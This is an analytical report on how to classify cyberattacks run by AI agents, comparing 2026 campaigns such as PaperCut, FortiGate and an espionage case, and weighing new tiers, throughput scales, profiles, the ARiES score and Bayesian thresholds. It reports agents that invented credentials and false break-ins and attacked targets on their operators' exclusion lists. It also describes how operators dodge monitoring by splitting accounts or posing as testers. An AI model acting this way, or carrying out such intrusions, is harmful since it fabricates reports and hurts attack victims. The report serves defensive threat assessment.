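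Both grades are therefore tentative. The operator could combine several models into a working system but left the server exposed, which suggests OC2. The results are at least OC2, because the system apparently stole data from real sites through newly patched flaws. In 2024, an attacker who did this routinely would have looked like part of an OC3 group, but the model now supplies that skill, and media and education websites are rarely hard targets.

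### Credential theft and rented frameworks

Google Threat Intelligence Group described a shorter operation on 8 September. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a financially motivated attacker used a group of agents to obtain thousands of third parties' login details. CyberInsider adds that the six hours included both building and launching the system. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared agent instructions.

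The intrusion took place between April and June, so it came before PaperCut despite the September date. The thousands of credentials may not represent thousands of victims. Amateurs can often use exposed passwords, so the credentials alone support OC1. The cloud intrusion makes OC2 more likely for both the operator and the results.

Other attackers use ready-made frameworks, which vary in how much they leave to people. Google saw one attacker use CAIRN, an open-source multi-agent framework, during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Another used a modified version of PentAGI, a similar system, to scan organisations across Asia from late August to early October. Riley says the frameworks automated separate steps of these operations, so people probably connected the steps.

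Check Point, an Israeli security company, found more delegation when it examined Artex, a security-testing platform that criminals have adopted. Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports that Check Point could see the attackers' consoles, which are unusually good evidence of who gave which instruction. The attackers set an objective at the start and left the agents to find weaknesses, exploit them and pursue the objective.

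### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Decisions people kept | Breached | Hardest step | Duration | Errors and noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's espionage case | Targets and every escalation | A handful of about 30 | Finding and taking valuable internal data | At least part of a ten-day investigation | Invented passwords and discoveries; several requests a second |
| FortiGate | Probably direction throughout | Over 600 devices | Taking over accounts and password databases | 39 days | Gave up on hardened systems |
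| PaperCut | Goal, exclusions, interruption | 395 named organisations | Domain administrator at 12 of them | Under four hours to first victim | Attacked countries on the exclusion list |
| exploit_agent | Set-up | Undisclosed | Turning new patches into working attacks | Unclear | Exposed server; heavy traces |
| Credential theft | Prompt and prepared instructions | Thousands of credentials | Breaking into cloud infrastructure | Under six hours | – |

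The second table gives the grades, along with the evidence most likely to change them.

| Campaign | Operator | Results | What would change the grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's espionage case | OC3–OC4 | OC3 | The victims' names and defences |
| FortiGate | OC1 | OC2 | A successful attack on a hardened network |
| PaperCut | OC1–OC2 | OC2 | The operator's prompts |
| exploit_agent | OC2 | At least OC2 | A list of victims and who ran the later scripts |
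| Credential theft | OC1–OC2 | OC1–OC2 | How the attacker entered the cloud systems |

AI made the clearest difference in the FortiGate case, where it raised a weak operator by a class. The espionage group could probably have achieved equally good results with its own staff. A model that adds a fixed amount of skill to whoever uses it would produce roughly this pattern, because that skill helps a novice more than an expert. This explanation is only a guess, since there is just one clear case on each side.

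The three criminal campaigns all have results grades of about OC2, although they differ in speed and human involvement. The FortiGate attacker seems to have directed the work for 39 days and compromised about 15 devices a day. The PaperCut operator launched a campaign overnight that hit 11 organisations in less than half a minute, and exploit_agent apparently needs no human involvement between the patch and the attack. On RAND's scale, criminals' use of agents changed little between February and November 2026.

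Counting each campaign as one operation doesn't fix this. At one working day per victim, PaperCut would represent 3,160 staff hours and FortiGate 4,800. The labour count would therefore rank FortiGate higher, although it was the slower and simpler campaign. PaperCut's operator needed only hours to reach the first victim and used an exploit that the attacker had to develop first.

### Whether the later campaigns lack depth too

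Amazon took the attacker's retreat from hardened systems as a sign of efficiency and scale without deeper technical skill. That is probably true of this attacker, but the retreat is weak evidence for it, because a skilled attacker with plenty of easy targets would also move on.

Suppose an unskilled attacker abandons a hardened target 95% of the time, and a skilled one who only wants money does so 80% of the time. Seeing an attacker give up then multiplies the odds that they are unskilled by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If the skilled attacker is instead a spy who needs that particular target and would give up only 20% of the time, the same observation multiplies the odds by almost five. An assessor should therefore find out what the operator wanted before treating a retreat as evidence of low skill.

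PaperCut is better evidence of high throughput and little depth than FortiGate is. The agents had already entered all 395 organisations, so attackers skipping well-secured targets can't explain the small number of takeovers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, takes a similar view of attackers in general. He told Matthews that they mostly go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

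What happened after a security update to PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, supports the same conclusion. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the update on 21 October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

Justin Elze's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, published by TrustedSec, argues that attack frameworks succeed through volume and persistence and don't need new exploits. Elze counts follow-up requests, which a framework adapts as it goes, as part of "volume". These requests provide the variety between attempts that Lohn assumed in his model. Including them also makes volume harder to separate from skill, since choosing a good follow-up takes skill.

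exploit_agent fits the picture less well. Working out a flaw from a change in the code is a real technical skill, and the system does it repeatedly without help. But Google expects attackers to prefer recently fixed flaws to unknown ones because a patch gives the model a limited amount of material to study. The depth goes into an exploit that can then be used on every site that is slow to update, so in practice it serves throughput.

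Google's count of exploited zero-days could be a sign of growing depth. Attackers exploited 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. More capable agents might explain the rise, but so might more attackers, and the count doesn't separate the flaws that agents found from the rest.

The espionage campaign doesn't fit this pattern at all. Its operators chose about 30 organisations and needed information from those in particular. Google has also reported that a China-linked group is building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. States have the strongest reasons to aim agents at difficult targets, and their campaigns are also the most likely to stay secret.

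The choice of model may matter as much as the operator's aims. The PaperCut agents used a cheap DeepSeek model, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face used models that OpenAI had not released or had stripped of safeguards. Criminal campaigns from 2026 therefore show what operators did with the models they could get, mostly against victims they didn't care about individually, and are poor evidence that agents can't intrude more deeply.

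### When noise doesn't matter

Otto reports that Google's researchers found the new tools faster but less stealthy. An unrestricted agent tries many things and leaves traces of each, which for now makes it easier to detect. This should lower a results grade only if detection would have stopped the attack.

Suppose defenders react to an intruder at a constant rate, taking an average time R, and the intruder needs a time T to reach the goal. The intruder's chance of finishing first is e^(−T/R). A quiet human who needs two days succeeds about 51% of the time if defenders take three days on average to react. An agent that needs only seven minutes succeeds about 50% of the time, even if it is so noisy that defenders react in ten minutes on average.

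Speed can therefore make up for a lot of noise when the goal can be reached quickly, such as copying a password database. It doesn't help an operator who wants to read a ministry's email for a year, because an agent this noisy would have almost no chance of lasting that long against defenders who react within ten minutes. Noise is a good reason to withhold an OC4 grade, which usually implies long and hidden access, but a poor reason to lower a fast criminal campaign from OC2 to OC1.

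In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns for Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, and found agents that used standard tools but left recognisable signs of automation. In one investigation, Unit 42 saw an attacker's whole toolkit because the agent had started a file server in its own home directory. That agent, which also used a DeepSeek model, had been downloading public exploit code and trying it on targets.

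Mistakes like this one affect which campaigns are discovered. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, Unit 42 read files that an agent had published by accident, and Anthropic saw the espionage group because it was using Anthropic's own service. Operators who run a private model and secure their servers would avoid all three kinds of discovery. Agents are probably quieter, and their operators more careful, than the known campaigns suggest, but nobody can estimate the difference from those campaigns alone.

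## Choosing between a new tier, a second scale and a profile

The FortiGate, PaperCut and exploit_agent campaigns all have results grades of about OC2, although one covered 600 devices in 39 days and another broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. An assessor can record that difference by adding a tier for agents, adding a second scale, or replacing the overall rank with a profile. The assessor can also keep the human tier and leave the difference out. The choice depends on who will use the record and who might try to influence it. A developer may want a low grade for its model, a security vendor may want a high grade for an attack it stopped, and an operator would prefer no label.

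### Keeping the human tier

An assessor can report just the agent's results grade, which suits an organisation deciding how much security to buy. A school with a PaperCut server needed protection against an OC2 attack whether the attacker had one victim or 395, and RAND's security levels already link OC2 to a set of defences.

The grade doesn't show the number of victims, any harm to outsiders or the operator's share of the work. A novice with a good agent gets the same grade as a professional without one, although far more people could use a good agent than could become professionals.

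The easiest way to game this grade is to manipulate the test. A developer that wants its model to stay below OC3 can allow ten tries where a criminal could make thousands. A vendor can inflate the grade by judging a long campaign on its luckiest break-in. Reporting the number of tries beside the grade makes both tricks easier to spot.

### One tier for all agents

People who sort incoming incidents may want a simple label for agents. The HACCA threshold is the closest thing to an agent tier, but it still uses a human yardstick, since a system has to run OC3 operations to qualify. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* proposes labels that depend only on how much of the attack the AI performs, which the security company calls a "gradient of autonomy":

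- In an AI-generated attack, a model produces something, such as a script or a fraudulent message, and a person uses it.
- In an AI-augmented attack, a model contributes while the attack is running. LameHug, malware used against Ukrainian government targets in 2025, asked an online model for its next commands.
- In an AI-orchestrated attack, an agent carries out the steps towards a goal that a person has set.

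The labels help responders decide where to look. Existing tools can often catch AI-generated material because they inspect whatever the attacker delivers. LameHug's commands differed between victims, so its traffic to the AI service was one of the few reliable signs.

Autonomy is a poor basis for ranking threat actors. An "orchestrated" tier would include both an agent that guesses passwords on thousands of firewalls and one that breaks into a hardened ministry. The tier would overrate the first agent if it sat above OC3 and underrate the second if it sat below. A single campaign can also fit two labels. Sophos lists the breaches of Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 as AI-generated, because the attacker had models write scripts and tools, but it also counts parts of the campaign as AI-orchestrated.

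Operators and victims can both easily manipulate whether an attack is placed in this tier. An operator can keep an attack out of it by approving every step without reading it. A victim may blame "autonomous AI" rather than admit to a weak password, because an autonomous attack sounds harder to prevent.

### A second scale for throughput and persistence

A national cybersecurity agency or an insurer needs to know how many victims to expect at once and for how long. It could keep RAND's classes for depth and grade throughput and persistence separately. The boundaries below are invented to show how this might work:

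| Grade | Throughput: targets at the same time | Persistence: time unattended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Fewer than 10 | Less than a day |
| B | 10–99 | 1–6 days |
| C | 100–999 | 7–29 days |
| D | 1,000 or more | 30 days or more |

The scheme needs both letters. With only the lower one, a campaign that hit 1,000 organisations in five hours would get an A, the same as one intruder at one firm. With only the higher one, a program that tried a single password each month for a year would get a D.

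Neither letter shows what happens to a target. A thousand failed logins and a thousand takeovers get the same throughput grade, so the letters mean little without the OC class. They also don't show whether the attacker is an AI, because a simple self-spreading worm could get two Ds. That doesn't matter to an agency that has to help the victims, but anyone who wants to count AI attacks would need another field.

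The scale's weak point is its counting rules. An operator can split a fleet among several providers so that each sees only a small fleet. A vendor can inflate a campaign by counting every scanned address as a target, so the scale has to include a definition of a target, for instance a system the agent tried to break into at least once.

### A profile with no overall rank

Zhang proposes grading a threat actor on six attributes and keeping the grades separate. Five attributes have five levels each and the sixth, infrastructure, has four, which allows 12,500 profiles.

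| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | Use when an agent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Achieves things with AI that the field thought impossible | Mostly describes the operator |
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery | Describes only the operator |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster doing everything | An institution of 100 or more people | Describes only the operator |
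| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Still applies |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Still applies, if the record gives a date and price |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Applies to the campaign, but not to time unattended |

Zhang's two examples show why he keeps the grades separate. One is a lone graduate researcher who is planning a biological attack and has expertise and several months but little money. The other is a criminal group of five with moderate funds and AI skills, limited knowledge of its targets and at most a week. Both could be called "moderately capable", but they call for different tests. A test based on the researcher should measure whether a model helps with planning, while one based on the group should measure whether it speeds up research on targets. The profile therefore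 works best for people who design evaluations. Zhang wants developers to set it before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

#### Which attributes still make sense for software

Zhang defines prior domain knowledge as expertise that an actor has independently of AI, so an agent has none, however well it hacks. Zhang also measures organisational capacity by the number of people, so one operator with 1,000 agent instances gets the lowest grade. But the reasons Zhang gives for why organisation matters are that large groups can divide labour, work in parallel and continue after failures, and a fleet of agents may be able to do all three.

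Giving the fleet the top organisational grade would also mislead, because copies of one model share more weaknesses than a hundred employees do. It would be more useful to record how many instances there are, whether they share progress and whether they run on different models.

Technical sophistication measures how well an actor can use, host and modify AI models. It would describe the agent itself only if the agent ran without an operator and had to host its own copies. Infrastructure applies better to agents, because its levels distinguish resources the attacker controls, such as a fleet on the operator's own machines, from those someone else can withdraw, such as a fleet on a commercial service. But the boundary is hard to apply. Zhang gives his criminal group the level for self-owned infrastructure, even though he describes its infrastructure as rented.

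Zhang based the time-horizon levels partly on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone detects them. The global median in 2025 was 14 days, according to Google's incident-response unit Mandiant. That figure depends on the defenders' alertness as well as the attacker's patience. It also doesn't show whether a person was present throughout, so an agent's record needs a separate entry for the number of days it ran unattended.

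Attributes that describe only the operator are still worth recording, because an assessor needs them to grade the operator. But the profile would also need rows for the agent's own depth, throughput, persistence and failures.

#### What a profile hides

A profile does not show which of two incidents is more urgent. If one attacker has more money and the other has more time, a responder with one free team still has to decide which incident comes first, and may not record why.

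Assessors can also manipulate a profile by choosing which attributes to include. Zhang cites a study of six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social performance. Their ratings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measured different attributes. A developer could similarly omit an attribute on which its model looks dangerous, or give a range so wide that no test could contradict it. A fixed list of attributes would at least make omissions visible.

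### Adding the attributes into one score

Anthropic also measures several attributes, but it adds them up. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
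| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical sophistication, outside intelligence and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could contribute to the harm, and how far the interface allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. This is reasonable for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks one of the three fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve attention, and they describe two that multiplication would miss. In one, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally creates an exploit that could spread by itself. In the other, a criminal has built working malware but has no known victim yet. If the inexperienced user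 scored 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, multiplying the scores would give 0, while adding them would give 45.

The drawback is that ARiES doesn't predict success, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Very different cases can also get the same score. A state team that got little help from the model might score 35 + 5 + 20, and a novice who got a lot of help might score 5 + 35 + 20. Both total 60, but better safeguards on the model would do much more to stop the novice.

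ARiES helps a model provider decide which accounts to investigate. An operator can lower the score by spreading the work over several accounts and companies, or by posing as a security tester, as the espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 did.

The results weaken the case for tiers based on an attacker's apparent skill. Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation. For the number of techniques an account used, the correlation was 0.27. The true relationship may be stronger, because these figures come only from accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and Claude graded the sophistication.

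The espionage group scored the full 100 points. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because of the software it built around Claude, which let the model carry an operation from one stage to the next. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one group, and the score already includes points for automation and impact. The group's operators still directed the final download of data, yet a future attacker who needs no such involvement could not score higher.

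#### Whether MITRE has an entry for orchestration

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that gives each known attack technique an identification number. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 of their observations to version 18 of the catalogue. But they found no number for AI that links the stages of an attack, changes course in real time and acts without human intervention, although this behaviour set the most dangerous attackers apart. In June 2026 Anthropic was discussing possible changes to the catalogue with MITRE.

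MITRE had already published version 19 by then. The April edition of its *Updates* (2026) gives the release date as 28 April and does not list AI orchestration among the biggest changes. The security company SCYTHE names two AI techniques in that version, "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", which both describe an attacker using AI as a tool.

Version 20 followed on 13 October. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for the Mexican government breach, which it describes as AI-assisted. The catalogue's section on company networks grew from 222 techniques to 227 across all subjects. The announcement does not specify whether any of the new techniques covers autonomous orchestration, so assessors should check the current list before repeating Anthropic's finding.

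MITRE's related catalogue, ATLAS, mainly covers attacks on AI systems. Its closest entry is "Deploy AI Agent", which PromptRiskDB's *Deploy AI Agent* describes as launching agents inside a victim's environment. The entry records where an agent runs but not how much it decides on its own.

Orchestration may not belong in ATT&CK as a technique. Most techniques are actions, such as stealing passwords, whereas orchestration is a way of choosing and ordering actions. A field describing the whole campaign, which listed the decisions people kept for themselves, would be more informative than a number meaning "autonomous".

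### Setting a threshold from several uncertain factors

Regulators and developers need to know when to act, and they cannot work that out from a profile alone. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues criticise the yes-or-no limits in developers' safety policies for ignoring likelihoods and being hard to update. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain factors with arrows showing which ones influence others.

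To build a Bayesian network, researchers break a threshold into measurable factors and list the possible states of each. They then use test results, incident data and expert judgement to estimate how likely each state is, given the factors that influence it. The network combines these estimates into probabilities that the overall risk is, for example, low, medium, high or intolerable. New evidence about any factor changes the result.

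Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into revealing information or opening malicious files. In their diagram, a model's command of language and the quality of email filters both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

A very small network for agents could have two factors, depth and throughput. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent is highly skilled and, independently, an 80% chance that it can attack many targets at once. These invented figures give the chance that the risk is intolerable in each case:

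| | Many targets | Few targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly skilled | 60% | 30% |
| Less skilled | 20% | 2% |

The overall chance of intolerable risk is 28%. It would rise to 54% if a test showed that the agent was highly skilled, and fall to 16% if the test showed that it was not. Learning the agent's throughput would move the chance to 32% or 10%, which is a narrower range. Evaluators with money for only one test should therefore measure skill.

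The method is far from ready for use. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks, and they note that data are scarce, experts disagree, and there is no standard way to convert test results into probabilities. The network also cannot calculate what counts as intolerable, which is a choice for society.

In the example, lowering the 60% estimate to 30% would cut the overall figure from 28% to 20%, enough to escape a rule requiring action at 25%. A developer could game the network this way but would have to defend a specific number, which is harder than defending a phrase such as "meaningful uplift".

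### Whether agents need their own category

The first argument against a separate category is that the operator or deployer remains responsible for what the agent does. Even in the attacks that Sophos calls orchestrated, a person chooses the goal.

Defences also respond to what attackers do, regardless of who they are. A login system that requires a code as well as a password resists a stolen password whether a person or an agent enters it. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues in the programme of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, although the names of the threats change. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) similarly argues that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but does not change the underlying actions. Anthropic's data support this, since every observation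 fitted an existing technique.

The most persuasive objection is that the category might soon be outdated. A tier for "shallow but fast" attackers would suit the criminal campaigns of 2026. But Guru and colleagues already describe Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws, and the GPT-6 Astra models later broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. Criminals will probably get similar models eventually. Assessors who had learned to associate agents with shallow attacks would then underestimate them.

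Ordinary accounts are changing too. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of its study, although better detection may explain part of the rise. Guru and colleagues expect the techniques that now distinguish the riskiest accounts to become common.

But human tiers understate mass harm. Suppose each of 395 OC2 victims needs three days of a specialist's time, or 1,185 days in all. If the attacks are spread over a year, five full-time specialists can handle them. If the attacks all happen on one day, with the same tier and techniques, a team of 50 needs almost five weeks, and the last victims wait that long for help.

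Speed can also defeat a defence that would otherwise work. An organisation that takes two weeks to install updates is safe from an attacker who needs three weeks to write an exploit, but not from one who needs a day. Sophos, which thinks existing tools may catch many AI attacks, considers scale and speed the main problem.

The backlog is a good reason to record throughput and speed, but a weak reason to reserve a tier for AI, because a worm that hit the same 395 organisations on the same day would create the same backlog. The objection about rising skill also applies mainly to a single agent tier. A second scale would remain useful because a highly skilled agent could still be rated for throughput and persistence.

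### A record for an invented agent

In this invented example, an operator rents a ready-made attack framework and tells it to steal payroll data from small firms. The framework runs 300 instances, which attack 2,900 firms over nine days and get into 240 of them.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hardest target reached | Took over every account at a 200-person firm with basic monitoring. It managed this at six of the 240 firms it entered, with instances sharing what they learned |
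| Simultaneous targets | 300 |
| Unattended days | Five, until the model provider closed the account |
| Recovery after losses | Replaced 40 lost instances within five hours, but could not replace the closed account |
| Failure modes | Reported 31 break-ins that never happened, attacked nine organisations on the operator's exclusion list, and failed at the same type of login page in every instance |
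| Operator's contribution | The goal, a list of targets, $6,000 and an account with a second provider, which kept the fleet going for four more days. No technical decisions |

The four options would report this agent as follows:

| Option | Report |
| --- | --- |
| Human tier | OC2 |
| One tier for agents | Autonomous agent |
| Human tier with a second scale | OC2, throughput C, persistence B |
| Profile | All six entries, with no overall grade |

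A small firm deciding what security to buy needs only the OC2 grade. A national agency would also want the throughput grade, because it has to prepare for hundreds of victims at once. Only the profile includes the attacks on excluded organisations and the fleet's need for a second account from the operator to continue after the provider closed the first.

Without the extra rows, a profile based on Zhang's six attributes would leave out almost all of this. The operator would get the lowest grade for technical sophistication, knowledge, organisation and infrastructure, the second-lowest for money and the middle grade for time. Someone who spent the same $6,000 over nine days on fraudulent emails written by a chatbot could have an identical profile.

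If the operator had approved each break-in without looking at it, the agent would not have been labelled "autonomous" and its persistence grade would have been A instead of B, even though the same 240 firms would have been victims. If the agent's next version could do to a well-defended company what takes ten professionals several months, its human tier would rise to OC3, with or without the second scale, and the first row of its profile would change, but its label under the single tier for agents would still be "autonomous agent".
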